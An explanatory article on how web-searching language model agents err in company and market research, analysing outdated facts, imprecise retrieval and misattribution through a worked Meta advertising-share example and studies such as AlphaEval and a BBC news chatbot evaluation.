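# Errors of web-searching language models in company and market research: outdated facts, imprecise retrieval and confused attribution

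## How does a language model research a company on the web, and where can it go wrong?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a request. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing. Model memory is the set of facts from that writing that the model can reproduce without looking anything up. It includes few or no facts from after the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data largely ends. A company may have changed its chief executive, raised money or published new accounts since then, so developers now give many models a search tool. A web-search agent is a model that, over several steps, sends queries to a search engine, opens pages and writes an answer from what it finds.

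People use these agents to look up revenues, funding rounds, market sizes and prices. The reports read well and include links, but they also contain a few recurring kinds of error: last year's figure instead of this year's, a number from the document next to the right one, or a correct fact attached to the wrong company. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test built from the real work of seven companies, introduced names for several of these errors.

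Such a product combines a model with a scaffold, the software that supplies tools, instructions and limits. Claude Code and Codex are commercial examples of scaffolds. The scaffold can change how well the same model performs. Lu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in both, and it scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex. An error rate therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold. A deep research system is a web-search agent, or a team of them, with a scaffold built for long reports with citations.

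### The search loop

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep research agent's work as a repeated cycle of planning, searching and summarizing. Before the cycle begins, the model either answers from memory or searches, and products differ widely in how often they search. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Some of the difference comes from the instructions a product gives its model. When the researchers gave another OpenAI model, o4-mini, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. That is still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140, so most of the difference between these two comes from the models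 themselves.

If the model searches, it needs a plan, which may be a single query for a short question. A deep research system breaks the request into parts. The agent in *DRBench* (2025), a test of research for businesses, can list areas to investigate, along with the expected sources and the criteria for success.

The model then writes search queries, which are much shorter than the requests behind them. Nearly 80% of the user prompts that Amani and colleagues examined had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The model therefore has to leave out some of the request, and in a question about a company it may omit the words that specify the year or the definition.

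The search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, an address and usually a short extract of text called a snippet. The agent can open some of these pages or answer straight from the list. Answering from snippets is risky because a snippet may be old or leave out a sentence that qualified it. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial search, therefore treats snippets as a way to find pages and expects the evidence to come from pages the agent has opened. But agents don't always open pages. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. The model opened no pages in 53.6% of the episodes in which it searched.

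Web pages are long, so an agent that runs for many rounds has to condense the ones it opens. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) reproduces the instructions for one agent, which allow it to plan, search, draft or revise the report, summarize and give the final answer. The summary replaces the record of earlier rounds. If it omits a detail, such as that a figure includes Canada, the agent loses that detail unless it finds the page again. The DRBench agent instead stores what it reads in a database, which it queries when it writes the report.

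When a language model writes its answer, it combines retrieved text with what it learned in training, and readers usually can't tell which is which. Its citations can also be incomplete. In the answers that Amani and colleagues checked, some claims were based on pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. To find out where an error entered, a researcher needs the trajectory, which is the full record of plans, searches, page readings and drafts. Commercial products rarely provide this record in usable form, so Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct trajectories from what the products' web pages displayed.

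### False statements and unsupported statements

A sentence in the finished report can be false or unsupported by the sources the agent retrieved, and these are separate faults. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications of language models, distinguishes answers that are correct but ungrounded from answers that are grounded but incorrect.

Walters and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an article on PayPal's own website. The article was out of date, because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, two weeks after the model's knowledge cutoff. The answer was false even though the cited article supported it. If the model had named Lores and cited the same article, its answer would have been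 true, but the citation would not have supported it.

Zhan and colleagues further divide unsupported claims into misattributions and fabrications. A claim is misattributed if the cited page does not support it, though another page the agent retrieved may. It is fabricated if nothing the agent retrieved supports it. The term "fabricated" is a little misleading, because such a claim can be true. If the name Lores had come from the model's memory and no retrieved page had supported it, it would count as a fabrication even though it is correct.

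If a correct answer has a broken citation, a reader cannot tell it from a lucky guess without redoing the research. In FinFIRST, about one in six correct answers lacked complete evidence. Even when a current source supports an answer, the answer may be wrong. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes answers that agree with the evidence they cite but rely on unreliable or deliberately false pages.

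### A worked example: Meta's share of a market

FinFIRST consists of 123 questions that finance professionals wrote and checked. One question is about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The agent must calculate Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all social media advertising revenue in the United States that year, using the latest data available on 30 June 2026.

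The answer requires figures from two documents. Meta's *Earnings Presentation Q1 2026* (2026) has a chart of advertising revenue by region. For the United States and Canada, the four quarters of 2025 are 18.259, 20.045, 21.331 and 25.643 billion dollars, which sum to 85.278 billion. The market total, 117.70 billion dollars, is in IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), an annual survey that the accounting firm PwC conducts for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body. Dividing 85.278 by 117.70 gives 72.45%.

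A person with both documents open could do this in a few minutes. It is hard for an agent because similar but wrong numbers surround the right ones. Meta's chart covers nine quarters, from the start of 2024 to the start of 2026, so the 2024 figures appear beside those for 2025. The request for the "latest" data can also mislead the agent, because the four most recent quarters are not the four quarters of 2025. One row of the chart covers the region, while the totals above it cover the whole world. The next slide has the same layout and regions but shows total revenue, which includes headset sales and other income.

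Meta assigns revenue to regions in two ways. Its slides sort revenue by where its users are, while its annual accounts, which edgar.tools (2026) reproduces, sort it by the addresses of its customers, the businesses that pay. When an advertiser in China buys advertisements for American users, the revenue counts under the United States and Canada on the slides and under Asia-Pacific in the accounts. Total revenue for the United States and Canada was 87.199 billion dollars by user location and 78.866 billion by customer address. Both figures are official, and their labels are the same or nearly the same.

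In market research, an agent first has to find the right edition of a report. IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2024) contains results for 2023, and the results for 2025 came out in April 2026. An agent that matches the year in the question to the year of publication will open an edition one year too old. In the correct edition, the digital video total of 78.0 billion dollars overlaps with social media revenue because it includes video on social platforms. Adding rounded figures can also introduce errors. IAB prints social media revenue for each half of 2025, and the halves sum to 117.8 billion dollars rather than the full-year figure of 117.7 billion.

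The table works out what each of these mistakes would do to the answer.

| Mistake | Calculation (billions of dollars) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.278 ÷ 117.7 | 72.45% |
| Wrong entity: Meta worldwide | 196.175 ÷ 117.7 | 166.67% |
| Wrong period: the quarters of 2024 | 70.415 ÷ 117.7 | 59.83% |
| Wrong period: the four latest quarters | 90.686 ÷ 117.7 | 77.05% |
| Wrong metric: total revenue, by user location | 87.199 ÷ 117.7 | 74.09% |
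| Wrong metric and definition: total revenue, by customer address | 78.866 ÷ 117.7 | 67.01% |
| Wrong source: market total for 2024 | 85.278 ÷ 88.7 | 96.14% |
| Wrong category: digital video | 85.278 ÷ 78.0 | 109.33% |
| Arithmetic: adding the rounded halves | 85.278 ÷ 117.8 | 72.39% |

A reader would spot 166.67% as an error at once, and probably 109.33%, because both appear to show a part larger than the whole. But 74.09% and 67.01% look plausible. Each comes from genuine figures and correct division, and the agent could link every number in it to an official document.

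FinFIRST divides the 100 points for this question among the steps a model has to get right: 20 for identifying the two documents, 50 for extracting the figures, and 30 for the sum, the division and the final form of the answer.

An agent can also calculate the right ratio and then misinterpret it. IAB counts revenue in the United States only, while Meta's figure includes Canada. The question explicitly asks for this mismatched ratio, so 72.45% is the correct answer. If the agent then wrote that Meta holds 72.45% of American social media advertising, the claim would be false even though both underlying figures are true.

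### Why companies and markets are hard

Unlike the height of a mountain, facts about a company change over time and often lack a single accepted definition. Revenue changes every quarter and a chief executive can change overnight, while the old pages stay online, often on the company's own site. Reporting periods differ, and companies and trade bodies define regions and markets in different ways.

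A model can also confuse two things that share a name. When surveying other tests of financial agents, Wang and colleagues had to distinguish two unrelated tests from 2026 that are both called FrontierFinance. An agent that searches by name can find the wrong one, and the figures it copies will then be accurate but describe the wrong test.

Secondary pages introduce their own errors, and the same error can appear on several sites. Stock Alarm, a website for investors, lists Meta's 2025 revenue by region with separate rows for the United States and "US & Canada", so it counts American revenue twice. This gives a total of 275.75 billion dollars instead of 200.97 billion, and a share of 28.6% for the United States and Canada instead of 39.2%, the share based on Meta's accounts. Tickergate's *Meta Platforms (META) Revenue & Revenue Breakdown* has the same rows and the same 28.60%. An agent that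 compares the two sites will find that they agree, but they most likely use the same data feed, and if so, the second page doesn't confirm the first.

A single page can mislead an agent. The subheading of *IAB*, a TV Technology article on the IAB results, gives digital video revenue as 74 billion dollars, but the body gives it as 78 billion, which matches IAB. An agent that stopped at the subheading could cite a current article from a specialist publication for a figure that is 4 billion dollars too low.

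The table below lists the main kinds of error by the stage where they usually arise. Stale-data substitution, which means giving an outdated fact in place of the current one, appears twice because the outdated fact can come from the model's memory or from an old page.

| Stage of the loop | What goes wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request, planning | The plan drops a condition, such as the year or the region | Misread request |
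| Choosing whether to search | The model answers from memory, and the fact has since changed | Stale-data substitution |
| Querying, picking results, opening pages | The page is on the right subject but is the wrong edition, table or definition | Imprecise retrieval |
| Querying, picking results, opening pages | The page was right once and is now out of date | Stale-data substitution |
| Taking notes | A correct figure loses its company, period or metric and gains another | Attribution confusion |
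| Calculating | The inputs are right and the sum, unit or rounding is wrong | Arithmetic error |
| Writing | The report contains a claim that nothing retrieved supports | Fabrication |
| Citing | The link leads to a page that does not support the claim | Misattribution |
| Starting the next round | New searches build on an earlier mistake | Propagation |

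## What kinds of error were found in company and technology research, and in what proportions?

Lu and colleagues sorted the retrieval failures in AlphaEval into five types and estimated each type's share. The two most common were imprecise retrieval, at about 35% of failures, and stale-data substitution, at about 30%. These estimates are rough and come from a small set of tasks.

### How AlphaEval works

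To build AlphaEval, researchers spent about a month with each of seven companies, learning how its staff worked and what they would accept as a good result. They then turned the staff's work into 94 tasks that a program could set and grade. The tasks cover human resources, finance, procurement, software, healthcare and technology research.

The five error types come from the 11 technology research tasks, which require web searches and a written report. In one, the agent acts as an industry analyst and has 20 minutes to report on startups that were selling AI agents in 2025. The report must cover startups that raised more than 100 million dollars, startups that failed or were bought, takeovers by large technology firms, and the use of Anthropic's Claude among companies linked to the startup accelerator Y Combinator. The researchers estimate that a professional would need about 242 hours for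 all 11 tasks, or 22 hours for each.

The researchers tested six models. Three were proprietary: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The other three, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The researchers ran the models in four commercial scaffolds and tried 14 of the 24 possible combinations: all six models in Claude Code, four in Codex, three in GitHub Copilot and one in Cursor.

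Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models under test, graded each report against a list of weighted points. Average scores on the technology research tasks ranged from 48.36 out of 100 for GPT-5.2 in Claude Code to 76.36 for Claude Opus 4.6 in GitHub Copilot. The mean over all 14 combinations of model and tool was 62.0, the highest of the six fields.

The researchers then looked for the causes of failure in about 130 results. The table shows the five types they found in technology research.

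| Type | Share of failures | Name in AlphaEval | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise retrieval | about 35% | Imprecise retrieval | A survey of the right field that lacks the required papers |
| Stale-data substitution | about 30% | Factual hallucination | An old funding round in place of a newer one |
| Rigid search | about 15% | Rigid search strategy | A report template with the facts left blank |
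| Attribution confusion | about 10% | Attribution confusion | The right paper with the wrong university |
| Positive-news bias | about 10% | Positive-information bias | A startup's distressed sale that no model reported |

Errors in the finance tasks also included invented market data, poor choices between conflicting sources and figures in the wrong table cells, but the five types do not cover these.

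### An old funding round

One task asked about the Series F funding round of Harvey, a startup that makes AI software for lawyers. Harvey raised 160 million dollars in that round at a valuation of 8 billion. Claude Opus 4.6 instead reported an earlier round, a Series D of about 300 million dollars at a valuation of about 3 billion. It also left out the number of lawyers who use the product, which the reference answer gave as 74,000. It did not warn the reader that its figures might be out of date.

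The reference answer was right. Harvey (2025) announced the 160 million dollar funding round and the valuation on 4 December 2025, and the number of lawyers matches the figure in SiliconANGLE's *AI-focused legal startup Harvey raises $160M to expand platform capabilities* (2025).

But every figure the model gave was true of a round ten months older. Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that February that Harvey had raised 300 million dollars in a Series D at a valuation of 3 billion. The term "factual hallucination" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the model made something up. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey raises $160m at $8bn valuation + launches Shared Spaces* (2025) reports that Harvey also raised a Series E in June, which the model missed.

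The reference answer also soon went out of date. Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports another funding round on 25 March 2026, shortly before AlphaEval came out in April. Harvey (2026) announced a further round in September.

| Date of round | Amount raised (millions of dollars) | Valuation (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (Series D) | 300 | 3 |
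| June 2025 (Series E) | 300 | 5 |
| December 2025 (Series F) | 160 | 8 |
| March 2026 | 200 | 11 |
| September 2026 | 550 | 15.5 |

The question is still fair if it specifies the Series F. If it were about Harvey's latest round and had the same reference answer, the judge would now mark a correct reply as wrong.

Lu and colleagues think that the search failed and the model answered from memory. They attribute the error to the model rather than the scaffold because it appeared in both Claude Code and Cursor. Their explanation is plausible, but articles about the Series D are still online, and the model could have found the same old article in both scaffolds. The trajectories would show which happened, but the researchers do not reproduce them.

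### The wrong research papers

In tool-integrated reasoning, a language model writes a short program, runs it and continues its reasoning from the result. The marking list for a task on this subject required three papers from early 2025. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) examines how to reward a model for using tools well. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) presents models trained with such rewards to solve mathematics problems with code. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) describes a similar method called ZeroTIR.

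No model found all three. Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor wrote the best report, a long survey that showed a real understanding of the field, but it covered related papers, including *ReTool* (2025), instead of the three.

ReTool is very close to what the task required. Like ToRL, it trains a model by reward to use a code interpreter, and both methods were tested on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Lin and Xu (2025) discuss the two papers one after the other in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*. A specialist could reasonably choose either for a survey, so whether leaving out ToRL is an error depends on how clearly the request pointed to it, and Lu and colleagues do not print the request.

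The survey's fault was that it omitted items on a list, though it may have contained no false statements. The equivalent in market research would be a good overview of online advertising written without consulting the IAB report that the client needed.

The models also made up technical terms, writing "precision ceiling" and "generalization ceiling" where the expected terms were "empirical support" and "feasible support". Lin and Xu define a model's empirical support as the set of outputs it produces with at least some minimum probability, and its feasible support as the set of problem-solving strategies it can carry out within a given length of text. The invented terms don't have these definitions, and a reader who searched for the invented terms would not find the research. Lin and Xu's paper, published in August 2025, is not one of the required three, so the marking list seems to have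 drawn on a fourth paper.

### Giving up the search

GPT-5.2 made 5 to 75 search attempts per task. On some tasks, its output cited "tool limitations" and gave a template with placeholders instead of facts. In the same environment, Claude Opus 4.6 usually attempted 30 to 50 searches before writing anything, changing its keywords and switching between several databases of research papers.

Rigid search is a way of working, not a fault in the finished text, so it can lead the agent either to leave a gap or to fill it with an old fact. A template full of placeholders is useless, but the reader can at least see that facts are missing, which was not true of the Harvey figures.

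It is less clear whether longer searches would help. In *SciExplore* (2026), a test of scientific research, systems that searched more were more accurate. GPT-5.1 with search made fewer than two searches per question and did poorly, while deep research systems searched far more and did best. But deep research systems differ from ordinary ones in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show whether the extra searching made them more accurate.

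A better test is to change the search limit for a single model. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web browsing on Korean subjects, raised the limit from 10 searches to 20 for two models. Accuracy fell by 1% for one and rose by 4% for the other. Most models also searched more on the questions they got wrong, probably because harder questions take more searching. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.21 searches on the questions it got wrong and 7.09 on those it got right.

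The quality of what an agent finds seems to matter more than the number of searches it runs. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) tested six agents with the same search engine. Accuracy was more closely related to the share of relevant evidence an agent retrieved than to its number of searches. Useful pages often turned up early, and the best agents repeated themselves far less than the others.

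Agents can still stop too soon. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) found that the number of new facts per search dropped quickly over the first three searches, yet GPT-5 tended to answer before it had enough evidence. Together, these results suggest that an agent gains little from repeating similar queries and more from trying a different kind of query, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it switched databases.

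### The right paper with the wrong details

In a clear case of attribution confusion, Claude Opus 4.6 found the ToRL paper on one task but credited it to "Tsinghua University & ByteDance". The paper lists Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two research organizations, SII and GAIR. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model took the wrong names from another paper in its search results.

The model's second mistake is harder to judge. It gave ToRL's accuracy as 43.3%, while the reference answer was 62.1%. Li and colleagues report both numbers. The 43.3% in their abstract is ToRL's score on the 2024 AIME, and 62.1% is its average on five mathematics tests. The model's figure is therefore wrong only if the task asked for the average or the model presented 43.3% as the average.

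The reference figure of 62.1 also doesn't match the paper's five scores (43.3, 30.0, 82.2, 49.9 and 75.0), which average 56.1. An agent that read the table correctly and calculated the average itself would have disagreed with the reference answer. Pengfei Liu is the corresponding author of both ToRL and AlphaEval, so even someone who knows the paper well can easily miss such a slip.

In another case that Lu and colleagues put under this type, GLM-5 had the right source but attached its two findings to the wrong methods. It wrote that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, preserves a model's old abilities, and that reinforcement learning, which trains it by reward, enables new ones. The paper had found that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities and supervised fine-tuning enables new ones.

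### Missing bad news

Robin AI was a London startup that, like Harvey, sold AI tools for legal work. City AM's *Nik Storonsky-backed Robin AI seeks rescue buyer after fundraise falls short* first reported that the company was for sale on an insolvency marketplace, after it had failed to raise 50 million dollars and cut a third of its staff. Legal IT Insider's *Robin AI listed for distressed sale* (2025) confirmed the listing, which set a deadline of 13 November 2025 for final offers. Microsoft later hired at least 18 former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Brings Former Robin AI Legal Tech Employees Into Fold* (2026).

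None of the models in AlphaEval reported the sale, although the task asked about AI startups that had failed. Lu and colleagues explain that the models searched for phrases such as "AI agent startups 2025" and got results full of successful funding rounds. The search results were skewed, but the models had also left part of the request out of their queries, since none searched for startup failures or bankruptcies.

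"Positive-news bias" may also be the wrong name, because all the models missed Gamma as well, a successful company with 100 million dollars of annual recurring revenue and only 50 employees. A bias towards companies often covered as "AI agent startups" would explain both omissions.

Robin AI may not have belonged in the answer. Lu and colleagues describe what appears to be the same task in two ways. In the main text, it covers startups that raised more than $100 million, including those that failed. Bloomberg Law reports that Robin AI had raised at least $61.5 million by late 2024, and its next attempt to raise money failed, so it probably falls below the threshold. In the appendix, the threshold applies to only one of the report's four topics, and Robin AI would qualify as a failed startup.

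The researchers also call it a "Series C failure". Robin AI described its 2024 fundraising as a Series B of $26 million and a separate $25 million outside its normal funding cycle. The phrase is accurate only if it refers to the company's failed attempt to raise $50 million.

Many tests would not detect this kind of omission, because their questions have the same gap. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) explains that when programs generate questions in proportion to news coverage, few of the questions are about bankrupt or delisted companies. A model could score well on such a test and still miss most business failures.

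### Differences between models and scaffolds

Lu and colleagues also profiled each model on the technology research tasks. The last column of the table adds the range of each model's average scores on those tasks across scaffolds.

| Model | Usual number of searches before writing | Hallucination | Typical behavior | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30–50 | High | Fills gaps confidently with old data | 68.18–76.36 |
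| GPT-5.2 | 5–75 | Low | Varies in persistence, sometimes returns templates | 48.36–68.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10–20 | Low | Cautious, admits uncertainty | 58.55–65.45 |
| GLM-5 | 5–10 | Medium | Reverses findings | 51.36–59.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5–15 | Medium | Moderately persistent, stronger in some fields | 53.73–59.18 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 3–5 | Medium | Right direction, wrong details | 50.73 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the best scores but the worst rating for hallucination. This may be because a task's score is a weighted sum of components that can't fall below zero, so a report with many of the required facts can score well even if it also contains false ones. A manager who chose a model by its score could end up with the one most likely to present old figures as current. The hallucination ratings are only impressions, since the researchers publish no counts or definitions for "high", "medium" and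 "low".

The scaffold affected how long a model searched. On one task, GPT-5.2 scored 0.4 out of 1 in Codex and 0 in Claude Code. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to Codex's instructions, which encourage more tool use, and conclude that a scaffold can make a model more persistent than it is in other scaffolds.

The averages over all 11 tasks support this for GPT-5.2, which scored 48.36 in Claude Code, 60.27 in Codex and 68.27 in GitHub Copilot. Not every model scored higher in Codex than in Claude Code. GLM-5 did, by 8.55 points, but Kimi K2.5 scored 5.45 points lower and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.82 points lower.

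Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the tests for only one combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Over three runs, its technology research score averaged 75.82, with a standard deviation of 3.56. The 95% confidence interval they report, 72.26 to 79.38, is just the average plus or minus one standard deviation. The standard formula for three runs gives an interval of about 67 to 85. If other combinations vary as much, the smaller gaps between scaffolds are weak evidence of real differences. The 20-point gap between GPT-5.2 in Claude Code and in GitHub Copilot is much harder to explain by chance.

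### How reliable are the shares?

The percentages in AlphaEval are shares of errors, so they do not show how many reports contain each type of error. Suppose an agent writes 11 reports with 20 errors in total, and six of those errors (30%) are outdated facts. The share of reports with an outdated fact would be 9% if all six were in one report and 55% if they were in six different reports.

One type of error can also make up a larger share of the total without becoming more frequent. If seven of the 20 errors (35%) were imprecise retrieval and a better search tool removed them all, the share of outdated facts would rise from 30% (six of 20) to 46% (six of 13).

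The number of failures behind the percentages is unknown. Fourteen combinations and 11 tasks would give 154 results, but Lu and colleagues do not explain their figure of about 130 or say whether it includes other fields. If there were 130 separate failures, the two largest shares would each have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The gap between 35% and 30% is too small to show which type of error is more common.

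The true uncertainty is larger because the failures are not independent. No model found all three papers on tool-integrated reasoning. If each of the 14 combinations counted as one failure on that task, this single question would account for 14 of the 130 failures, or nearly 11 of the 35 percentage points.

Lu and colleagues do not state who labelled the failures, how many people did so or how often they agreed. To measure agreement on the grading, two experts and the LLM judge each marked the same 1,000 cases, and the experts agreed with each other on 84.7% of them. However, people who agree on whether a report meets a requirement may still disagree on why it failed.

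AlphaEval's researchers sorted failures by underlying cause rather than by symptom, which makes the failures harder to label. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts independently labelled 50 trajectories and revised their categories until they reached a consensus. They found it easier to label failures that left visible evidence, such as code that contradicted the report, than failures that required a judgment about the agent's thinking.

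The types also overlap. The Harvey error is both an outdated fact and a case of finding the wrong announcement. The models may have missed Robin AI because of a bias in the search results or because they didn't try other queries. The five shares add up to 100%, so each failure seems to have only one label. If different labellers had moved a third of the outdated facts to imprecise retrieval, the two largest shares would be 45% and 20%.

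Imprecise retrieval and attribution confusion together make up about 45% of the failures, but all the examples of them come from tasks about research papers. The examples of outdated facts and missed news concern companies. An agent that looks up revenues or market sizes might make the same kinds of error in quite different proportions.

Results from other tests suggest that it would. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) categorizes failures across the whole process, not only retrieval. Failures at the writing stage make up 38.76% of the total, and nearly half of those are a type called strategic content fabrication. AlphaEval's five types do not include fabrication, although some of its outdated facts might count as fabrication if they came from the model's memory. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) applied the same categories to several tests and found that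 the stage at which agents most often failed changed from one test to another. A firm that wants to know which errors to expect would therefore have to count them on its own tasks.

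## Why do agents find a source that is close but not the right one?

The most common retrieval failure in AlphaEval was imprecise retrieval, in which an agent finds the right subject but not the right document or figure. Its examples, such as the three missed papers on tool-integrated reasoning, come from only 11 tasks, but a study of chatbots and news counted similar errors on a much larger scale. Other studies kept full trajectories, which show at which step the agents went wrong.

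### Six chatbots and two weeks of news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six commercial chatbots, each with its own web search. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC News services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write 150 questions a day about specific details in the articles, such as a figure, a place or a date. Each question had five possible answers, and the wrong ones were near misses, such as the number for part of a group instead of the whole. All six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions, for a total of 12,600 answers.

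The chatbots chose the right answer from five options 88.1% of the time, ranging from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. But people rarely give a chatbot options to choose from. When the researchers asked one day's questions with and without the options, accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 71% without, so removing them more than doubled the error rate.

Three LLM judges then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers from the main test into eight types.

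| Type of error | Number | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 581 | 38.8% | The chatbot found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 490 | 32.7% | It found a relevant source with different details |
| Answer formatting | 137 | 9.2% | It had the right information but gave a malformed answer |
| Inference override | 123 | 8.2% | It replaced the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs |
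| Entity misbinding | 67 | 4.5% | It tied a fact to the wrong person, organization or place |
| Reading comprehension | 49 | 3.3% | It had the right source and misread it |
| Temporal misalignment | 27 | 1.8% | It confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 23 | 1.5% | It lost or misapplied a qualifier, such as "proposed" |

The first two types make up 71.5% of the errors. Source divergence is close to what Lu and colleagues call imprecise retrieval. It accounts for 32.7% of all errors, while their 35% is a share of retrieval failures only, so the similarity between the two figures is probably a coincidence. Source divergence occurs in 3.9% of all 12,600 answers.

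Judging by the accuracy figures, two OpenAI models made nearly two thirds of the errors. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, made about 650 and GPT-5 about 315. The table therefore mostly reflects their mistakes, and the best chatbots could make a different mix of errors. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, overrode the evidence in 21.2% of its errors, compared with 5.8% to 9.7% for the other models.

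All three judges agreed on 54.5% of the errors, and two of the three agreed on another 36.1%. On the remaining 141 errors, each judge chose a different type, and a fixed order of priority determined the label. Even if all 141 were wrongly assigned to the first two types, those types would still account for 62% of the errors. The division between those two types is less certain, because a judge has to decide how relevant a page must be to count as a different source rather than a failed search. The researchers have not yet compared the labels with human judgments. It is also unclear which models did the labelling, because the researchers name different versions of GPT and Claude as judges in different parts of the paper.

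### Three forms of source divergence

In source divergence, a chatbot finds a page on the right subject and reports its contents accurately, but the page gives a different fact from the one asked for. Suzgun and colleagues describe three forms.

A chatbot may rely on a source in another language. One Hindi question asked what percentage of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language shipping reports give 10% to 12%. GPT-5 answered 10%. Both figures could be correct, because they differ in scope and date.

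Every chatbot was least accurate in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited the English Wikipedia more often than any other site, although it accounted for only 3.1% of the citations. The researchers suggest that English sources may dominate coverage of these events, that training may bias the models towards English, that search engines may rank English pages higher, or that the models may write queries that favor English pages. They also sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have strengthened the effect.

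The second form is a source with the wrong scope. A chatbot might give a country's crude oil imports instead of its total imports, or the number of men who play cricket instead of the number of men and women. The source can also cover the wrong period. *LifeSearch* (2026) tested research agents on everyday and work tasks and found that when a task asked for information up to an earlier date, agents sometimes used current web data, so their figures were accurate but fell outside the requested period.

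A question about American tariff revenue in 2025 is close to market research. The BBC reported 240 billion dollars, but Gemini 3 Pro answered 320 billion. It had found that number on two pages, which seemed to confirm each other but measured different things. One page gave the total customs and excise duties collected by November, a broader category than tariffs. The other gave an annualized rate, meaning what a year would bring in at the current pace.

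In the third form, a displaced quotation, the question is about what a particular speaker claimed, but the chatbot cannot find the article and answers from general knowledge of the subject.

The source an agent finds can also be more accurate than the reference source. The BBC wrote that 125 million viewers watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl. Gemini 3 Pro found that the game averaged about 125 million viewers, while reports on the show gave 135 million or 128.2 million. It chose 135 million, which counted as an error. If the audience data it found were right, the BBC had reported the game's audience as the show's, and the reference answer repeated the mistake.

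### What carries over to companies

These percentages come from news questions and probably don't hold for company research. Each question depended on a detail in an article published that day, often about a local event that few other sites covered. A large company's revenue appears on many pages, so an agent is less likely to find nothing and more likely to find several slightly different figures. Searching for facts about a small private company may be more like searching for local news.

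Of these errors, wrong scope applies most directly to company research. Several mistakes in the worked example about Meta are errors of scope, such as using worldwide revenue for a region. The language problem could affect research on companies that publish mainly in Hindi or Japanese, if the agent uses an English summary that rounds their figures or covers a different period. A displaced quotation might occur when the agent gives an analyst's forecast instead of the chief executive's.

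Agents can also pick the wrong number when sources give an amount in different currencies. One question asked for the budget per episode of a Canadian television series, which the BBC gave as less than 5 million Canadian dollars, or 3.6 million US dollars. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found two pages with the 5 million figure and another that gave "about $3.6 million". It answered 3.6 million Canadian dollars because that figure looked the most specific.

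### From the query to the page

Whether an agent sees the right page can depend on how it writes its query. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* compared six agents on a collection of about 100,000 documents, in which human annotators had marked those sufficient to answer each question. On average, the agents found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the marked documents. The researchers attribute the gap to how the agents wrote their queries, since all six used the same search engine.

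A misread clue can send every later query in the wrong direction. In one question from that study, the agent had to identify a state from clues and name its bird. One clue was that the state borders a region of a neighboring country. GLM 5.1 took this to mean that the state could be outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India and interpreted the other clues to fit. It answered with the Himalayan monal, but the correct answer was Idaho's mountain bluebird. Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another and found the correct answer with almost the same number of searches as GLM 5.1.

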